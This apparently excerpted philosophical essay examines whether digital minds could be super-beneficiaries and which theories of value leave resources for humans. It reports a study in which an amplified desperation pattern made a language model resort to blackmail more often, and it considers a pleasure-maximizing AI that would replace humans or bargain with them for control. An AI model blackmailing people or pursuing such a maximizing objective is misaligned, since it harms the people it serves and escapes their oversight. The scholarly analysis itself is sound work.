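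In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers objects that fast reproduction does not make anyone a super-beneficiary. Suppose there are a trillion digital minds, each using as many resources as a human and feeling as much pleasure. Together they feel 125 times as much pleasure as eight billion humans, but they also use 125 times the resources, so neither a single mind nor the whole group gets more pleasure from the same resources than humans do. Mathers allows that the passage on reproduction may just be in the wrong part of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

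The objection is correct. A total-pleasure maximizer gains nothing by replacing humans with digital minds whose only advantage is their number if each uses as many resources as a human. Copying a mind saves the resources needed to raise and educate a child, but most of the case for greater efficiency has to rest on digital minds needing fewer resources to run. Large numbers of them could still leave humans with a small share of the world's resources, as in Parfit's Z.

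Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. Digital minds would not need physical housing or transport, or suffer from bad weather, disease or ageing. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument for the lower cost and cite no source.

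A human body uses about 100 watts, so if we count only the energy in food, a digital mind would have to run on less than one watt to reach this ratio. The human brain alone uses about 20. But an average American uses nearly 10,000 watts once we include heating, transport and industry, and on that basis a digital mind could use about 80. The ratio is therefore much easier to reach when the comparison is with a comfortable human life rather than bare survival.

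### Counting copies

Copying adds to total pleasure only if each copy's pleasure counts separately. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively proposes that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once. If this is wrong and identical runs produce only one experience, a billion copies of the same blissful second are worth no more than one. A pleasure maximizer would then have to make its copies differ, which might take few extra resources.

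A different problem arises before the copying takes place. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan, 2015) examines the philosopher David Lewis's view that if one person is going to split into two, there were two people all along, sharing a body until the split. In the paper's example, six people are dividing a pie into six slices. One slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six has an appointment next week to split into a hundred people. On Lewis's view, those hundred people already share that person's body. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 units between them, while each of the hundred gains 31, or 3,100 in total. On this count, the whole pie should go to the person with the appointment, even if everyone will have forgotten it by the time of the split.

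Nobody in this example gets an unusual amount of pleasure from pie. For a digital mind, the appointment could be a schedule entry for the system to make a hundred copies of it on Friday.

Hedonists can avoid this result by adding up pleasure as it occurs. Before the split there is only one experience of eating pie, however many future people share it, so an equal division is still best. Briggs and Nolan think this is a promising reply. It conflicts with the view that a life which gets better over time is better than one which gets worse, even if both contain the same moments, but a strict hedonist already rejects that view.

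The same method deals with a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that they construct. In it, a dying person has had a life worth 1,000 units. A machine can split this person in two for the last week, but each of the resulting people will suffer 400 units of pain. If we add up whole lives, two lives worth 600 each are better than one worth 1,000, so the doctors should use the machine, even though everyone ends up worse off. If we add up experiences instead, the good past counts once and the pain counts twice, so the total falls from 1,000 to 200 and the doctors should not use the machine. Anyone assigning values to digital minds would also need to avoid counting a shared past more than once, because every copy would remember the original's past as its own.

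### Faster minds

Computer clock speeds are millions of times faster than the rate at which neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human minds. A mind running a thousand times faster would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, and they think subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being it gains. Unlike copying, speed benefits individuals who already exist, so it matters even to people who see no value in creating happy new beings.

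In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) questions whether subjective time is the right measure. A pain that lasts six minutes is no less bad merely because the person believes it lasted five. So if subjective time matters, it must be because of how the time feels, and Mogensen considers two theories of what that feeling is.

On one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to events around them. This may be why a driver who lost control of a car said that a few seconds felt like five minutes. But racing thoughts don't seem to make a pain any worse unless they also make it more intense.

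The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Mogensen sees only one general reason why more frames would make a pain worse. Each frame might be a short burst of consciousness followed by an unconscious gap, and extra frames would fill the gaps. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, filling every gap multiplies the pain by 1 + y/x. When bursts and gaps are equally long, the pain can at most double. For it to become a million times worse, we would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

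Many people find it more convincing that subjective time determines the amount of pleasure or pain when they think about simulations. Mogensen imagines a computer that reproduces the entire mental life of a woman named Simone, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems they must all contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Against this, he describes a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feeling it for two. Each moment of the shorter pain can be matched with a moment of the longer one that feels the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

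This shows that two experiences can match moment by moment without being equally bad, but it's less clear that the point applies to Simone. A computer simulating two seconds of constant pain at a fixed speed performs twice as many steps as one simulating one second, whereas every run of Simone's life has the same number of steps. Mogensen answers that a list of steps leaves out how long they take, and that experience happens in time. But a commenter on his summary of the argument, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, observes that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the delays between steps. If nothing is conscious during those delays, a slow run contains no more pain than a fast one.

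This dispute matters less than one might expect for maximizing total pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom note that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice as much hardware, at least at first. Suppose some hardware can run either one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed. The thousand slower minds produce a thousand years of pleasure in a calendar year, whether subjective time or clock time counts. The fast mind produces the same amount if subjective time counts, but only one year of pleasure if clock time does. A maximizer who agrees with Mogensen can therefore run more minds instead of faster ones.

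An AI that measured pleasure by clock time would also have a strange incentive to slow every mind down as far as it could. If memory is plentiful, hardware that could run a thousand minds at human speed might instead run a million at a thousandth of that speed, and by the clock they would have a million years of pleasure every year.

In the summary, Mogensen gives a credence of 10% to 30% that the speed of experience matters morally among animals, and says this estimate isn't very stable. Someone who gave the same idea a 20% credence for digital minds, and weighted values by their probability, would still count a year of a mind running a million times faster than ours as 200,000 human years.

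### Better and stronger pleasures

Human pleasure and pain evolved because they motivated our ancestors to survive and reproduce, not because they made them happy. We therefore enjoy food only as much as our hunger allows, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures. Not everyone can have the pleasure of high status. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "hedonic skew" for the possibility of designing minds that feel good much more of the time. Future technology could change humans in this way too, but it might require brain surgery or complicated drug treatment, and radical changes could destroy things about ourselves that we value. Designing a digital mind from scratch would avoid these problems.

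Mathers suspects that a mind which never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and be unable to do anything else. Hedonists need not consider this a defect, as Bostrom's hedonium illustrates. The objection is more serious if a good life requires a balance of different goods, since a mind that never gets bored has little reason to move from one good to another.

Hedonic range is the possibility of pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom support it with an evolutionary argument. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire. It gains far less per second by eating or mating, because starvation takes weeks and a minute of mating produces very few offspring on average. If the intensity of a feeling corresponds to how strongly it drives behaviour, natural selection would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures.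 A designer of digital minds could make pleasures as rewarding as those pains are unpleasant.

This argument supports only a limited increase. If the worst human pain is twenty times as intense as the greatest human pleasure, that is a reason to think pleasure could become twenty times as intense, but not a million times. Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss or misery further beyond human experience "might also be possible". But gains from different paths multiply. A mind that had pleasures twenty times as intense as a human's, and got 120 times as much life from the same energy, would produce 2,400 times as much pleasure per unit of energy.

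Mathers doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's. If we compare minds by assuming that their maximum experiences are equally intense, no mind can have a superhuman hedonic range. A commenter replied by imagining two brains that differ only in how sensitive their pain neurons are. If both receive the same painful signal, the more sensitive brain seems likely to suffer more. One could copy a human brain and make a series of similar changes, each making its pleasures slightly more intense. This might show that the final mind feels more than a human does, but perhaps not how much more, which we would need to know to maximize total pleasure.

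The commenter also pointed out a problem with making everyone's extremes equal. One person's worst pain might be twenty times as intense as their greatest pleasure, while another's might be forty times as intense. If we match their worst pains and neutral points, their greatest pleasures will differ. Mathers accepted that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

### Preferences and other goods

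If well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, a super-beneficiary is very easy to design. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a certain red button at least once. If a preference is just part of the best explanation of a system's behaviour, a machine could have one without being conscious. Some philosophers count only reasonable preferences. This restriction might exclude the preference about stars, as it would exclude a person's obsession with counting blades of grass. But designers could also give digital minds ordinary human wants, such as love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Satisfying any of these preferences adds to total pleasure only if the minds enjoy getting what they want.

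Extremely strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because there is no natural scale for comparing different individuals' preferences. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we measure a person's preferences by their choices between gambles. Suppose Ann prefers apples to bread and bread to cabbage, and is indifferent between getting bread for certain and tossing a coin for apples or cabbage. Her utilities could be 1 for apples, 0.5 for bread and 0 for cabbage. They could also be 1,000, 500 and 0, because Ann would make the same choices if we multiplied all her utilities by the same positive number or added the same number to each. So a machine with utilities in the thousands does not necessarily have stronger preferences than Ann.

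Preference strength is the least developed of the nine paths. We could rescale everyone's utilities so that each individual has equal influence, but then nobody could be a super-beneficiary through preference strength, and a digital thermostat might have as much influence as a person. Shulman and Bostrom also consider weighting preferences by bargaining power, which they think is dangerously close to saying that might makes right. They suggest that emotion and psychological complexity may help determine a desire's strength, but don't say how to measure either. Mathers objects that this hardly amounts to an argument that digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans.

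Digital minds could also surpass humans in the goods that objective list theories recognize. One could know more than any human, begin life with perfect moral motivation, keep up more close friendships for much longer, or pursue elaborate projects without losing interest. Mathers asks whether a mind designed to have as much as possible of one of these goods would have much of the others. If well-being depends on a balance among them, being superhuman in one may not be enough to make a mind a super-beneficiary. On an Aristotelian theory, a being flourishes by fulfilling its own nature. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could do this at least as well as humans, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

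### Giant minds or tiny ones

The last path is to change the size of the mind. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources feels c^a units of pleasure. With R units of resources, we can build R/c such minds, and their total pleasure is R × c^(a − 1). This total is highest with one giant mind if a is greater than 1, and with as many tiny minds as possible if a is less than 1. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. Even at the ideal size, the human design is probably not the best one. A large part of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as everyone else.

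*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) examines classical utilitarianism's implication that we should create a vast population of insects instead of a small population of humans if the insects would feel more pleasure in total. Sebo adds a version he calls "Pascal's bugging", in which the small beings are also very unlikely to feel anything. If there are enough of them, their total expected pleasure can still be greater than ours. His example is nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each.

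A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as nearly 290 million nematodes. If the resources needed to run a mind depend only on its number of neurons, that many nematode-sized minds could run in place of one human mind. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of being sentient and, if sentient, feels a hundred-thousandth as much pleasure as a human. Together, they would have almost three times the human's expected pleasure. If the chance is instead one in a million and the pleasure is a billionth of a human's, the human would have more than three million times their expected pleasure. Nobody has evidence showing which guess is closer to the truth, so an AI that maximized expected pleasure might commit all its resources on the basis of one of them.

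Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory but thinks that utilitarians may often avoid them in practice. We know little about how to give insects good lives, and most insects that hatch die young. It may also be more important for humanity to survive, so that it can create good lives in the distant future. These reasons to delay creating insects apply less to artificial minds, whose designers might be able to choose how they felt. Sebo thinks that solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds could plausibly support a much larger population than any biological alternative.

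In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, recent work on animals and computers implies a "radical deprioritization" of humanity. They note that one could instead find this result absurd enough to reject the principles.

### Whether machines feel anything

Bostrom and Shulman hold that the right kind of computation produces consciousness whatever hardware it runs on. They think it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree. They describe a program that learns from rewards and penalties while controlling a virtual animal. Given suitable virtual injuries, the program could learn to protect a damaged limb and look for virtual painkillers, which would meet the behavioural criteria scientists use to identify pain in animals. They admit that the program might still lack some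 important internal feature.

Much of the research in 2026 sets consciousness aside and looks for functional valence, meaning internal states that affect a system's behaviour as pleasure and pain do, whether or not the system feels them. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends this approach because we may be able to tell whether an AI is in a state that would be pleasant if the AI were conscious, even if we cannot tell whether it is conscious. The risk is that unconscious valence may be impossible, in which case we could not establish that an AI has valenced states without first establishing that it is conscious.

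In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews three of the main studies, all on large language models. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it read stories about 171 emotions. The main difference between the patterns of activity correlated strongly (0.81) with how pleasant or unpleasant people rate the emotions. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories, as we would expect if the patterns represent emotions in general, the way a novelist's knowledge of grief does. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels emotions as humans do.

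Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much models enjoy their conversations. They gave 56 models pairs of transcripts, laid out as if the model had taken part, and asked which conversation had made it happier. The answers were reasonably consistent, especially in more capable models. They also partly agreed with the models' ratings of single conversations on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. In twelve models, the researchers could predict the choices from internal activity almost as well as from a statistical model fitted to the choices themselves. However, the models were judging transcripts of conversations they had not had, and a system that feels nothing could still judge consistently which conversation a helpful assistant would prefer.

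In the third study, Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze in which some tiles earned rewards and others penalties. They then looked for a general internal measure of how well things were going for the model. Williams concludes that all three studies found internal states that influence behaviour, but that their methods cannot adequately distinguish valence from preferences, value judgements, beliefs about others' feelings or role-play. Several typical features of valence remain untested, and the evidence suggests that the models lack at least one of them.

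*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a search for a pattern of activity in AI models that represents pain specifically, rather than fear, sadness or bad news, and tests of what happens when researchers strengthen it artificially. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have found a pain pattern in 25 models, and that it responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. This response makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects the pain of characters in a text, but it does not show that the models feel pain.

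Some theories of consciousness give strong reasons to doubt that current AI systems are conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out indicators for one such theory, on which feelings depend on an organism's efforts to keep itself alive. Current language models have no stake in their own continued operation, so on this view they lack something that probably matters for pleasure and pain. Robots that had to maintain themselves might have it. If this view is right, Bostrom's plan of stripping a mind down to its reward circuitry could remove the conditions that make reward feel good.

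Evidence that a system is conscious would not be enough either. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats consciousness, valence and self-awareness as separate dimensions, so a system could be aware of itself without being able to suffer or enjoy anything.

Even if the states that Ren and colleagues measured were real pleasures, the results would not show whether the models are super-beneficiaries. Ren and colleagues gave each conversation a score, and the differences between scores predicted how often a model would prefer one conversation to another. If all of a model's scores and their margins of uncertainty were multiplied by a thousand, they would predict exactly the same choices. They also estimated a zero point, which separates good experiences from bad ones for a given model, but it does not provide a unit. A model's scores would be the same whether its best conversation contained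 more pleasure than a human lifetime or far less than a single human smile.

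## Which theories of value leave a share for humans

If digital minds can feel, and get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, then maximizing total pleasure means giving them all the resources. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether any other theory of value is better for humans. Hong wants an answer that works for people who think that only well-being has value and that we should always do whatever has the best results. They can't appeal to McMahan's constraints on killing, so they can object to replacing humanity only if a world with some humans is better than a world with none.

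### Ten for one

Hong assumes that the resources that keep one happy human alive could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being, so the same resources would produce a thousand times as much well-being. Beneficent Replacement is the principle that replacing one happy human with ten such beings always makes a population better if everything else stays the same.

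Suppose 100 humans use all the resources in some future. Replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries leaves 99 humans, and the principle counts this as an improvement. Each further replacement is also an improvement, and after a hundred steps there are a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than all the others. So anyone who wants to keep some humans has to explain at which step replacement stops making things better.

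On most theories of value, every step is acceptable. Suppose each human has 1 unit of well-being and each super-beneficiary has 100. On the total view, each step removes 1 unit and adds 1,000. On the average view, the first step raises the average from 1 to about 10, and the last brings it to 100.

Prioritarianism gives humans some protection against Nozick's monster, but not against replacement. If we take the square root of each being's well-being before adding, each replacement step removes 1 and adds 10 × √100 = 100. The monster's extra well-being counted for less and less because it all went to a single being, whereas each newcomer starts from nothing, so its first units count as much as anyone's. Hong adds that replacement would be an improvement even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, because ten very happy beings would still take the place of one.

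Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its well-being is above some level c. Each step then changes the value of the world by 10 × (100 − c) − (1 − c), or 999 − 9c. This is positive unless c is at least 111. But with c that high, even the super-beneficiaries' lives would make the world worse, and it would be best if nobody existed.

Variable value theories behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. They leave even less of a share for humans. Once there are many super-beneficiaries, another human adds almost nothing to the value of the total and lowers the average. Hong notes that creating more humans would therefore be worse on such a theory, even if they required no resources.

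The average view does reject Beneficent Replacement in some other populations. If a large population already averages 1,000 units, one human with 1 unit lowers the average less than ten super-beneficiaries with 100 units each would. But the average would be higher still if neither the human nor the super-beneficiaries existed, so the view still counts against the human's existence.

### Better for whom?

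Person-affecting views look more promising, because a being that would not otherwise have existed doesn't seem to benefit from replacing someone. Hong distinguishes weak and strong versions.

On a weak view, whether an outcome is better for particular people is one important consideration among several. Its supporters can therefore condemn the climate policy in Singer's example because the policy lowers total well-being. But if total well-being can be decisive there, it can also be decisive when super-beneficiaries would replace humans, and replacement may still be better overall.

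On a strong view, one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. Hong assumes that a good life is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. If both claims hold, a replacement makes nobody better off, so Beneficent Replacement is false.

Hong argues that the populations in the sequence cannot be equally good either. Suppose a world containing a super-beneficiary called Super Siri were exactly as good as the earlier world without her. Making Super Siri a hundred times happier would improve her world, making it better than the earlier one. But nobody in it would be better off than in the earlier world, which contradicts the strong view. Hong concludes that the worlds must be incomparable, and that a strong view has to treat any two different populations as incomparable. In a 2023 draft signed FSH, Hong concluded only that strong views do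 not count replacement as an improvement.

### When the humans already exist

Hong's sequence compares possible future populations, so the humans replaced by super-beneficiaries never exist. Killing humans who are already alive is different, because someone who dies at 30 but would have lived to 80 exists in both outcomes and is worse off in the one where they die at 30.

A strong view can therefore imply that killing and replacing people makes the world worse, but not that it makes the world better, since nobody gains. The argument about Super Siri shows that the two worlds cannot be equally good, but the world after the killing could still be worse than the original, however happy Super Siri became.

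In a footnote, Hong discusses a similar case, in which someone kills Alice to produce Bob, and treats the result as incomparable with a world in which only Alice ever exists. This follows if worlds containing different people are always incomparable, but a strong view doesn't require that. In another footnote, Hong allows that adding a person can make the world better if everyone else benefits too. If so, adding a person while killing everyone else should be able to make it worse. So Hong's claim of incomparability is plausible for humans who would never be born, but not for humans who would be killed.

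*Repugnance and replacement*, an online essay on population ethics, gives an example with living humans. The numbers are each individual's lifetime well-being.

| Option | 8 billion living humans | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Humans with artificial servants | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 trillion at 1 |
| Replacement | 10, because they die early | Never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 |

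On the total view, replacement is the best option. If only people alive now count, or only people who will exist whatever happens, having the servants is best and replacement is by far the worst.

Another view, based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta, first rules out any option that is worse than another with the same number of individuals, then picks the remaining option that is best for those who will exist whatever happens. The servants and replacement options both contain 11.008 trillion individuals, but replacement produces far more well-being, so the first stage rules out the servants option. The second stage then picks leaving humans alone, which is much better than replacement for the people now living.

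But replacement is the best option under some person-affecting views. Under one of them, proposed by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, the best option is the one that does the least harm. In the essay's version, the harm to each individual who exists is how far they fall short of the best life they could have had. Replacement harms eight billion people by 1,990 units each, about 16 trillion in total. Leaving humans alone harms over a trillion people by 1,000 units each, because they could have had servants, and the total is about 1,000 trillion. The servants option does even more harm, since the servants could have had 10,000 units each. Replacement does the least harm, largely because humans who are never born cannot be harmed.

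A person-affecting view can therefore protect living humans without protecting humanity's survival. If everyone now alive lived out a happy life and super-beneficiaries took the place of the next generation, this would be objectionable on a strong person-affecting view only if someone already alive minded or lost out. Shulman and Bostrom point out that person-affecting views also stop making a difference once the super-beneficiaries exist, the same weakness already noted in the prior existence view.

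### Priority for groups

Hong's own theory, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups as well as, or instead of, worse-off individuals. Hong supports it with judgements about ordinary cases. If two equally well-off people are equally qualified for a job, it may seem better to hire the one who belongs to a historically marginalized group. Or suppose we can either protect 100 polar bears, each with 5 units of well-being a year, or destroy their habitat to build a mall that gives 1,000 people an extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would save the bears. Hong explains this by saying that well-being counts for more when it goes to a group that has less of it, though one could also explain it by saying that diversity has value in itself.

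To calculate the value of the world, we add up the well-being in each group, put each group's total through a function g that flattens as the total rises, and add the results:

- value = g(well-being of humans) + g(well-being of super-beneficiaries)

Suppose humans receive h% of all resources and super-beneficiaries receive the rest. Each per cent gives humans one unit of well-being and super-beneficiaries 1,000. If g is the square root, the value of the world is √h + √(1,000 × (100 − h)). As with Nozick's monster, the best division is the one at which a small extra amount of resources would add the same value for either group, so 1/(2√h) = √1,000/(2√(100 − h)). This gives 100 − h = 1,000h, so humans receive 100/1,001 per cent of resources, or about 0.1%.

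If g is a logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. Nozick's monster likewise got no more than an equal share with a logarithm. The table compares the humans' share for several functions, where w is a group's total well-being.

| Function g | Humans' share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
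| w (the total view) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| ln w | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Hong uses only the square root and the logarithm, and says that the square root was chosen for its simplicity. A function that flattens faster, like the one in the last row, gives a larger share to the group that makes worse use of it. So the theory can support almost any share for humans, and anyone who wants a particular share needs a reason to choose a particular function.

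With the square root, no humans are left even in Hong's own sequence, where 0.1% of the resources would support only a tenth of a person. The value of the world is about 315.6 with one human left and about 316.2 with none, so the last replacement is still an improvement. At least one human survives only if there are enough resources for more than 250 humans. If today's eight billion people were using all the resources, about eight million could stay. With the logarithm, four billion could stay, but the world would contain only about half the well-being it could have.

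### Drawing the groups

Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and ranks worlds just as the total view does if everyone belongs to one group. Replacement is acceptable on both views, so the humans' share depends on putting humans and super-beneficiaries in different groups.

Hong suggests that a grouping matters if it helps to explain large differences in well-being. Humans and super-beneficiaries easily pass this test, but "people exactly as well off as Bob" might pass it too. Hong would exclude Bob's group because nobody thinks its members deserve priority. Hong compares this to David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened, which relies on similarity between possible worlds. We decide which similarities matter partly by asking which of those statements seem true. It is reasonable to develop a theory from such judgements,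 but doing so weakens this theory as a defence of humanity, because if we draw the groups to fit our belief that humans should get a share, the theory gives us no independent reason to hold that belief.

The human share also depends on the number of groups. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If those minds form 99 groups instead of one, the logarithm gives humans 1% of the resources instead of half. Humans could try to regain some of that share by counting each nation as a group.

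Splitting a group can also seem to create value without benefiting anyone. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of well-being, which has a value of about 31.6 under the square root. Then people start mistreating anyone who is bald, just enough to make the bald a separate group with 499 units, while everyone else has 500. The value of the world rises to about 44.7.

To avoid this result, Hong adopts a strong group-affecting principle, which holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable. Mistreating the bald then makes the world neither better nor worse. A weaker principle would treat effects on groups as one consideration among several. Because it would also count total well-being, it could condemn the mistreatment, which lowers the total, but it might approve of replacing humanity. Hong chooses the strong principle "in the interests of humanity".

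This choice limits which replacement scenarios the theory can compare. Humans already exist, so a world where they share resources with super-beneficiaries contains the same groups as a world where super-beneficiaries wipe them out. Hong's theory can compare these two worlds, and with a suitable function it ranks sharing higher. But a world where nobody ever creates super-beneficiaries contains only one group, so it is incomparable with both. On this theory, wiping out humanity is therefore worse than sharing with super-beneficiaries, but not worse than never creating them. As in the case of Alice, this seems wrong, since humans are worse off if someone kills them.

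We can also make the argument for replacement again if each batch of ten newcomers forms a new group, because every step then leads to an incomparable world and none makes things worse. Hong replies that we couldn't do this in practice, because we would have to treat every batch differently as a social group. But a designer of digital minds might be able to give each batch its own psychology, language and virtual society.

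### The few and the masses

In Hong's most worrying example, The Few are a handful of fabulously well-off royals, and The Masses are an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in The Masses or create one more royal, whose life would be just okay. The Masses have more total well-being because there are so many of them, so the theory treats them as the better-off group. Hong concedes that if g flattens quickly enough, the resource should be used to create the royal.

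Neither the square root nor the logarithm flattens that quickly. With a logarithm, doubling any group's total adds the same amount of value, and one okay life would not double the royals' total. The function −1/w favours the extra royal if The Masses are numerous enough. The square root has a milder form of the same problem. If The Few have 100 units and The Masses have a million, ten more units for The Few are worth as much as about 976 more for The Masses.

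Hong's first reply is to measure each group's well-being with a variable value theory, so that a group of miserable people cannot count as well off merely because it is large. The second is to accept the result. Humans are The Few compared with insects and The Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. A rule that always favoured large groups with low well-being might therefore give everything to insects, and one that always favoured small groups with high well-being might give everything to super-beneficiaries. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss both threats to humanity's priority. The second reply explains why humans might like Hong's theory, but a super-beneficiary could question whether that is a reason to believe it.

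The theory also makes the past relevant. Parfit objected that, on the average view, whether we should have children could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. On Hong's theory, their happiness could also determine whether a chocolate bar does more good if given to an Egyptian or a non-Egyptian. Hong welcomes this because it helps explain why a group might be owed reparations even after its members have caught up with everyone else. But about a hundred billion humans have already lived and no super-beneficiaries have, so if past well-being counts, the first super-beneficiaries would belong to the worse-off group.

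### Valuing variety instead

Another proposal gives weight to different kinds of experience, so it doesn't need to sort beings into groups. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) sets out this theory, which the philosopher William MacAskill is developing with Christian Tarsney. It begins with an argument that most existing theories favour endless copies of one efficient mind. If everyone in a world of varied, happy lives were raised to the level of the happiest, the result would seem better. If everyone were then replaced with copies of the happiest individual, levels of well-being would stay the same, so most theories would count the two outcomes as equally good. Those theories therefore imply that the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

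MacAskill rejects this conclusion and compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel under many small lamps. Each happy experience sends current to the lamps above its own kind and similar kinds. The first few brighten that part of the wheel a lot, but further ones add less and less, up to a fixed limit. Repeating the best experience forever would light only one small area.

Human experiences would add variety that hedonium lacks, so the best future would probably contain some. But they wouldn't have to belong to humans, because digital minds with humanlike experiences could add the same variety using fewer resources. In a reply to comments on the draft, MacAskill adds that even a joyful and varied future could miss most of the possible value if all its lives were of human origin, because it would exclude AI and alien forms of life.

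The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that most of us would choose a life of varied joys over one that repeated its single best moment, even though some moments in the varied life would be less good. This answer depends on treating different people like moments in one life, which many critics of utilitarianism reject. MacAskill thinks the theory's most serious problem is its treatment of suffering. If suffering also saturates, adding more of a common kind of agony hardly matters.

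### A ten-thousandth for humans

Humans could avoid competing with super-beneficiaries by never creating them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would overwhelm ours. But on many views, Shulman and Bostrom reply, a future without super-beneficiaries would lose most of its potential value. They look for a compromise and compare three policies:

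- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. The split matches what Hong's square root gives for a ten-thousandfold difference in efficiency, but Shulman and Bostrom propose it because people with different values could accept it. They don't claim that it is the best possible division.

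Humans would starve on 0.01% of today's wealth. The world would need to be 10,000 times as rich for them to keep what they have now. Whether they would get 90% of what they could want depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Suppose every tenfold increase in humanity's resources improves its future by the same amount. Humans would lose four of these increases under Policy C. The Sun gives out roughly 10¹³ times as much power as humanity now uses. With all of that power, humans would gain thirteen tenfold increases, and with 0.01% of it, nine, or 69% as many. With the stars of a hundred billion galaxies, the figures would be about 35 and 31, or 89%. So the 90% estimate is reasonable for a civilization that spreads across the universe, but too optimistic for one that stays in the Solar System, unless people run out of uses for wealth sooner than this assumes.

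Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a bargain like Bostrom's, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the other galaxies. It also casts doubt on such bargains, because some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. For them, 0.01% of the resources would be only 0.01% as good as having everything.

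The compromise is most attractive while nobody knows who will end up in control. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may both expect to do better by striking a deal than by fighting for total control. If humans and a pleasure maximizer had equal chances of winning, each could expect to get 50% of what it wanted by fighting. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, policy C gives humans 90% of what they want and the maximizer 99.99%. Humans should refuse it only if their chance of winning is above 90%, and the maximizer only if its chance is above 99.99%.

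A strict maximizer would still prefer to give humans nothing, just as it would prefer not to leave them the Milky Way. If the super-beneficiaries could feel 10³⁰ units of pleasure with all the resources, giving humans their share would reduce that total by 10²⁶ units, and the humans would feel only a tiny fraction as much pleasure from it. Someone unsure about population ethics might set the resources aside anyway, in case the maximizer is wrong about what matters, but a system that is certain of its objective would have no such reason.

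### Equal stipends and equal votes

Shulman and Bostrom think the agreement would be harder to keep than to describe. Ordinary principles of equality might be enough to deprive humans of their share, even if nobody adopted a total-pleasure objective or broke the law.

Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs. Its budget is twice what eight billion people need to survive. Then a million digital minds qualify for the same income, and their number doubles every month. After thirteen months there are slightly more than eight billion of them, and the income has fallen to about what a human needs to survive. A month later, it is about a third below that. Paying according to need would not help if the aim is to give everyone the same benefit. The money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year, so nearly all of the budget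 would go to digital minds.

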